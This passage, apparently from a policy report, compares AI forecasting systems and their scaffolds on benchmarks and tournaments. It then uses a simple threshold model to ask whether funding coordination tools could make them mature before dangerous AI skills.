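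Adding a supervisor, a further model that reconciles conflicting runs, also had disappointing results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a different system, recommends one, but in Murphy's preliminary tests a version of it did worse than a simple average. The two systems differ in other ways, so a supervisor may still be useful in some systems.

Scaffolding can matter more than training. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b with and without its scaffold of research and forecasting tools. Thinking Machines reports that the model trained without the scaffold gained 3 points and never reached the score that the untrained model had with it. Training with the scaffold added 7 points to that higher score, so the two methods worked well together.

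### ForecastBench with and without tools

Murphy's earlier version also compares systems that can search with some that can't, on the same ForecastBench questions from late 2025. Every forecaster in the table could see the market price for market questions. The last row shows the result of repeating that price on market questions and using a historical average on dataset questions.

| Forecaster | Search and tools | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
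|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | Yes | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 80.4 | 60.1 | 70.2 |
| Price or historical average | No | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |

Murphy's system did significantly better than GPT-5, but it also used a newer model, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the scaffold. Cassi's system, which later led the benchmark, was only 0.6 points ahead of GPT-5 at this stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro with search but no belief state scored 70.2, no better than GPT-5 without tools.

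Search probably adds little here because the market price already reflects most of the news, but it seems to matter far more when a model has no price to copy. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that removing search from AIA Forecaster made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test. The full system scored about 0.10 on 64 live markets, so if that was the same test, the version without search scored about 0.36, which is worse than always answering 50%. A model with out-of-date knowledge can be confidently wrong about events only days away. A foreign ministry watching a crisis with no market would be closer to this situation than to the one in the table.

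### The Metaculus Cup and Mantic

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. During the summer, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who told the newspaper that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Mantic came second, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026), and FutureSearch came fifth.

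Mantic adapts leading models from other companies and tests each change on past events. Its scaffold has a research phase, in which agents collect evidence, and a prediction phase, in which a model describes several scenarios for how and when the event could happen. For example, the model might give a 30% weight to a scenario with a 50% chance of war before the deadline, and a 70% weight to one with a 5% chance. The forecast would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5%, or 18.5%.

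The company also pays for specialised datasets that ordinary models can't easily access. It has not published an estimate of how much they improve its forecasts, and the Hindustan Times doubts that such extras decide the result, given how little Liang spent. It is also unclear which models Mantic used in the Cup. Aitchison and colleagues tested the combination they recommend in an experiment on old questions.

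The Cup is a noisy test with only about fifty questions each season, and its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus's separate bot tournament, which brings in professionals, is a better guide. The professionals beat the ten best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last two differences could easily be due to chance, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer.

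### How long a lead lasts

Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In autumn 2025, the top five bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question, while leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the bots' lead by that monthly improvement gives roughly 6 to 12 months.

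That range may be too high, because the top five of many bots were probably lucky as well as good. Astral Codex Ten reports that some people in the field think it is too low, and points out that the estimate was about nine months old by the summer of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's six-month estimate is at the low end of the range and comes without data.

Tournament results suggest that scaffolds have become more important. One of Metaculus's own bots, which used a fixed prompt and a news search, won the bot tournament in early 2025. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, for the first time, none of its bots finished in the top ten.

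A lead can be much shorter on other tasks. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples. Johan Land's system, built on existing models, led with 72.9% on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer. Google must have been working on Deep Think well before Land's result, so the nine-day gap doesn't measure how quickly a general model can catch up. But anyone counting on Land's lead would have had very little time to use it.

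A scaffold can remain useful after a newer model matches its old score, because the scaffold's developer can put the newer model inside it. Mantic and its rivals do this regularly. The scaffold's lead disappears only if newer models no longer benefit from it, as may have happened with the belief state and GPT-5.4, or if the model's own developer builds something better.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games, show how much a developer's own software can improve a model's performance. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, or scaffold, that treats all companies' models alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. Those features are useful for almost any long task, including a long attack on a network.

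### The same tools for attackers

The useful figure for sequencing is the gain in forecasting minus the gain in weapons-relevant skills. For example, if scaffolding advances forecasting by nine months and cyber skills by three, forecasting gains six months on cyber skills. If it instead advances cyber skills by twelve months, forecasting falls three months further behind. No study seems to measure both gains for the same models.

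Repeated attempts may well help attackers more than forecasters. An attacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked, and needs only one success. Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated network in 30% of its attempts on one of AISI's tests in April. At that rate, a model would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A forecaster with five different answers can't check which is right until the event happens, and so has to average them. Real attackers have less freedom to keep trying, however, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

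Other parts of a scaffold apply more evenly across domains. Searching, keeping notes and dividing work among sub-agents could help someone investigate a ceasefire or a company's computer network. Liang's small budget also suggests that attackers could build something similar for little money, although a good cyber scaffold may be harder to build than a good forecasting one.

Market prices, data on grain shipments or troop movements, and calibration on past forecasts are of little use to someone writing an exploit. Funders who want to help forecasting more than hacking could pay for these, for example by buying data for public forecasting systems or maintaining large collections of resolved questions.

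## A model of how far the order can be shifted

A real gain in forecasting or bargaining may be too small to change which skill arrives first. A simple threshold model can show how large the gain would have to be. The model is original to this report, and its thresholds and gains are invented.

### A threshold for each skill

Suppose a single index, like the ECI, measures general capability and rises by 15 points a year, roughly the pace Epoch AI reports for the ECI since April 2024. A skill matures (becomes good enough to matter) when the index plus any gain specific to that skill reaches the skill's threshold.

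If a coordination skill matures at a score of 170 and a dangerous one at 165, then without specific gains the dangerous skill matures first. At 15 points a year, the index takes another 4 months to reach 170. Epoch AI's real trend line has the same spacing, passing 165 in late August 2026 and reaching 170 around the start of January 2027. But nobody knows which ECI score, if any, corresponds to a useful treaty adviser or a dangerous hacker.

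Suppose developers add 8 points to the coordination skill through training, data or a scaffold. General progress adds that much in a little over six months, so the gain is similar to some estimates of how much scaffolds improve forecasting. The coordination skill now matures when the index reaches 162, which is 2.4 months before the dangerous skill does.

If half of the gain transfers, the dangerous skill also gets 4 points. It then matures at 161 and comes first again, by 0.8 months.

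| Gain in coordination skill | Share that transfers | Index when coordination skill matures | Index when dangerous skill matures | First to mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 170 | 165 | Dangerous, by 4 months |
| 8 | None | 162 | 165 | Coordination, by 2.4 months |
| 8 | Half | 162 | 161 | Dangerous, by 0.8 months |
| 12 | Half | 158 | 159 | Coordination, by 0.8 months |

In general, the coordination skill matures at an index of 170 − gain, and the dangerous skill at 165 − (transfer ratio × gain). The coordination skill comes first if its number is lower, which happens when:

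gain × (1 − transfer ratio) > gap between the thresholds

With a gap of 5 points, developers need a gain of more than 10 points if half of it transfers. At the ratio of 0.80 that Huan and colleagues measured between maths and other reasoning, they would need more than 25. Excluding the one benchmark that produced most of that figure, the ratio was 0.36, and a gain of about 8 points would be just enough. If all of the gain transfers, no gain is large enough.

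In the last row of the table, the coordination skill comes first, but steering also makes the dangerous skill arrive 4.8 months earlier than it would have without intervention. Forethought recognises this kind of trade-off in its appendices, and would compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with what the world could have done with the lost time. A lead of 0.8 months looks like a poor trade for those 4.8 months.

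### Perfect correlation and a changed order

Suppose three AI models have index scores of 150, 155 and 160, and their scores on both skills equal the index. The two skills have a correlation of 1, and a single factor explains all the variance. If each model gets an 8-point scaffold for coordination, the coordination scores become 158, 163 and 168. The correlation is still 1, even though the order in which the skills mature has changed.

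This happens because correlation ignores any constant added to every score. Even if only the best of the three models got the scaffold, the correlation would be 0.97. A large general factor is therefore compatible with both a fixed order and one that is easy to change. To tell which it is, researchers would need to measure the transfer ratio and the gap between the thresholds, which are not in a table of benchmark scores.

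### Less time as progress speeds up

The lead, in years, is:

(gain × (1 − transfer ratio) − gap) ÷ annual rise in the index

The top line, with an 8-point gain and no transfer, is a 3-point lead. That lead would have lasted 4.5 months before April 2024, when the ECI rose by about 8 points a year. It lasts 2.4 months at 15 points a year and about five weeks at 30.

The condition for changing the order doesn't depend on the annual rise. If progress doubles in speed, the dangerous skill's natural lead halves, from 4 months to 2, and the same 8 points still reverse it. But the coordination skill has less time to be useful, since a ministry can't learn to trust a new adviser twice as fast just because AI is improving twice as fast.

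Suppose governments take six months longer to start using the coordination skill than attackers take to start using the dangerous one. For governments to be using it first, the condition becomes:

gain × (1 − transfer ratio) > gap + annual rise × extra adoption time

The right-hand side is 5 + 15 × 0.5, or 12.5 points, so an 8-point gain is no longer enough. At 30 points a year instead of 15, it rises to 20. Cutting the adoption time by three months lowers it by 3.75 points at the slower pace and 7.5 at the faster one. Preparing institutions to use these tools therefore becomes more valuable as AI progress speeds up.

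Real progress also comes in jumps. Epoch AI's record score rose from 136.6 to 142.7 in about three months in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini at the top. A jump that size could carry a single release past both thresholds, so a planned lead of a few weeks might never happen.

Dangerous skills can also have specific gains. Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills were about six months further ahead of trend than its general capability, which would equal 7.5 points here. With that gain, the dangerous skill would mature at 157.5, and the coordination skill would arrive 3.6 months later despite its own 8-point gain.

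### Accelerating helpful tools

*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, makes the main case that steering is worthwhile. It argues that bringing an important application forward by decades is hard to imagine, but that a small push could be enough. In the threshold model, a small push can be enough if the gap is small and little of the gain transfers.

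They suggest collecting specialised data, such as examples of decision-makers' mistakes, and building benchmarks for negotiation tools so that developers have a target. Both would increase the specific gain. They also suggest improving the tools' interfaces and helping institutions prepare to adopt them, which would reduce the adoption time.

They also defend building scaffolds that the next generation of models will make obsolete, as long as the boost comes during a critical period. In the threshold model, that period is the 2.4 months in which the index climbs from 162 to 165. A scaffold that worked only with models at 150 would not change the order.

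A company might have built the same tool anyway. If the market would have supplied 4 of the 8 points, the coordination skill would have matured at 166 without the push, just after the dangerous one, so the push still changes the order. If the market would have supplied 6 points, the coordination skill would have come first anyway, and the money could have gone to something else. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and recommends choosing applications with weak commercial incentives. Treaty verification is probably a good candidate because it has few customers.

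Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's plan to influence how companies use their computing power looks harder. According to the introduction to a 2025 interview with Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to alignment and security when progress becomes dangerous, but none has committed to a particular share. Competition would be fiercest at that time. Companies that haven't committed a share to their own safety work seem unlikely to commit one to tools for diplomats.

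Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* applies similar reasoning to much larger changes. It suggests that the order of these changes "might be pretty malleable" and describes three possible paths. In one, AI changes little until automated research suddenly produces superintelligence. In another, AI transforms the economy first. In the third, "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information and make decisions before the most powerful systems arrive. Forethought would generally like these epistemic tools to come early.

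On the sudden path, steering has to happen in advance, because a 3-point lead would last about a week if the index rose by 150 points a year. This supports the advice in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) that tools for deal-making and decision advice should be in wide use by the time such an explosion is under way.

Adoption might not take long. Forethought points out that journalists could use automated forecasts in their articles, much as weather forecasters use satellite data, so most readers would never have to learn a new tool. That seems plausible for public warnings, but it helps less with treaty negotiations, where a few cautious officials have to trust the tool. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than it is about what the order will be.

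### Whether general progress makes steering pointless

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) take nearly the opposite view. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that barriers can delay these technologies but not prevent them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

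The evidence is mostly historical. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Spain and the Aztec empire had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency and professional armies.

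These examples show that inventions tend to follow soon after they become possible, but not precisely how soon, so they can't settle a dispute about months. Barnett and colleagues use GPT-4 as their AI example. They estimate that enough computing power to train such a model became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. That two-year delay is six times the gap between the skills in the threshold model.

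The comparison of civilisations is also weaker evidence about order than about outcomes. Mesoamerican peoples used zero without smelting iron, while Europeans had iron for well over a thousand years before they commonly used zero.

More importantly, Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology, and sequencing needs only a delay. Their argument is stronger against restrictions than against acceleration. If one company declines to build a profitable or militarily useful system, another may well build it, just as Héroult would have given the world cheap aluminium without Hall. That is a reason to doubt that developers can hold back dangerous skills for long, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a forecasting tool early.

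The Cosmos Institute calls the Mechanize position "technocalvinism" and compares it to a faith. It argues that people have steered technology before and calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy. The comparison with renewable energy is reasonable, since public support helped make solar power cheap, but that took decades. Someone trying to reverse a four-month gap has much less time to learn from mistakes.

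A narrower version of the swamping argument comes from the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson". As Econlib summarises it, researchers keep trying to build human expertise into AI systems, and general methods that use more computation keep beating those systems. In computer chess, for example, brute-force search defeated programs based on expert knowledge. The next general model might likewise outperform a negotiation tool built on diplomats' rules of thumb.

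In the threshold model, this limits how long the specialised tool stays ahead. An 8-point gain gives it a lead of about six months, after which a general model without the gain is equally good. But the tool could still cross its threshold first. The lesson is also compatible with giving the favoured skill better training data and more computing power, because general learning methods can use both.

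### Skills that need their own practice

The threshold model so far assumes that a rise in the index helps both skills equally. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that AI models become good at what they practise, rather than acquiring skills through a single growing general ability. Programming has advanced quickly because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other tasks, the internet has only descriptions and advice. He observes, for example, that there is no GitHub (a website where programmers share code) for "negotiating with Houthis".

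Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because what real people want can't be built into a simulator until they reveal it by making choices. Models would have to learn such skills by doing real work. He calls his claims bombastic, and the strongest version of them is hard to reconcile with the correlations between benchmarks from different subjects. But a weaker version could easily be true of bargaining.

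Suppose both skills start at 160, and each point on the index raises the coordination skill by only half a point. Without steering, the coordination skill takes 16 months to reach 170, a year longer than the dangerous skill takes to reach 165. However, an 8-point gain from steering saves 12.8 months in this case instead of 6.4, because general progress would have taken twice as long to provide it. If none of that gain transfers to the dangerous skill, the coordination skill arrives after 3.2 months, 0.8 months before the dangerous one.

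Steering is therefore most valuable for skills that general progress neglects, but these may also be the hardest to improve. If Reed is right, early use in real negotiations would both produce the training data and get officials used to the tool.

In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Tom Davidson expects data bottlenecks to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. If he is right, a shortage of negotiation records might delay progress in bargaining, but couldn't be relied on to keep AI from acquiring dangerous skills.

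### Slowing the whole frontier

Others would rather slow down AI development as a whole. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. It would require extensive verification because the two sides don't trust each other. People could still use current AI applications that are safe. The institute's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says governance research should mainly aim to make it possible to impose such restrictions, up to a complete halt to frontier AI development, once there is enough political will.

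Slowing everything equally doesn't change the order. If the index is at 160 and its growth slows from 15 points a year to 5, the dangerous skill arrives after 12 months instead of 4. That gives governments 8 more months to prepare, but the time the world has the dangerous skill without the coordination skill also grows from 4 months to 12.

A slowdown works much better when combined with steering. With an 8-point gain and no transfer, the slowdown extends the coordination skill's lead from 2.4 months to 7.2, which might be long enough for a government to use the skill.

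A complete halt at 160 would keep both skills below their thresholds. Developers could then bring the coordination skill to maturity by adding 10 points to it, and the dangerous skill would stay below 165 as long as less than half of that gain transferred to it. A halt at 167 would come too late to prevent the dangerous skill, and the coordination skill would still need a specific gain of 3 points to mature.

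This combination is close to what the physicist Anthony Aguirre recommends in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent the development of superintelligence and of AGI (artificial general intelligence) that people can't control, but his chapter "Engineering the future" encourages people to build many other kinds of AI. He would have to make sure that those other kinds did not together produce the dangerous abilities he wants to stop.

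No one can currently impose a slowdown of this kind. A 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that society may need the option to buy time, but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. It also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In another paper on Forethought's list, Avi Parrack thinks the United States could probably slow down and still compete with China, because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. He sees the main danger as a combination of setbacks, such as slowing down while export controls fail.

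In the threshold model, a country that slows only its own companies may not delay the dangerous skill at all, because the skill arrives when any sufficiently reckless developer reaches 165. The country could still delay its own coordination tools, unless it exempts them from the slowdown or pays for domain-specific gains to replace those its slower general models no longer provide.
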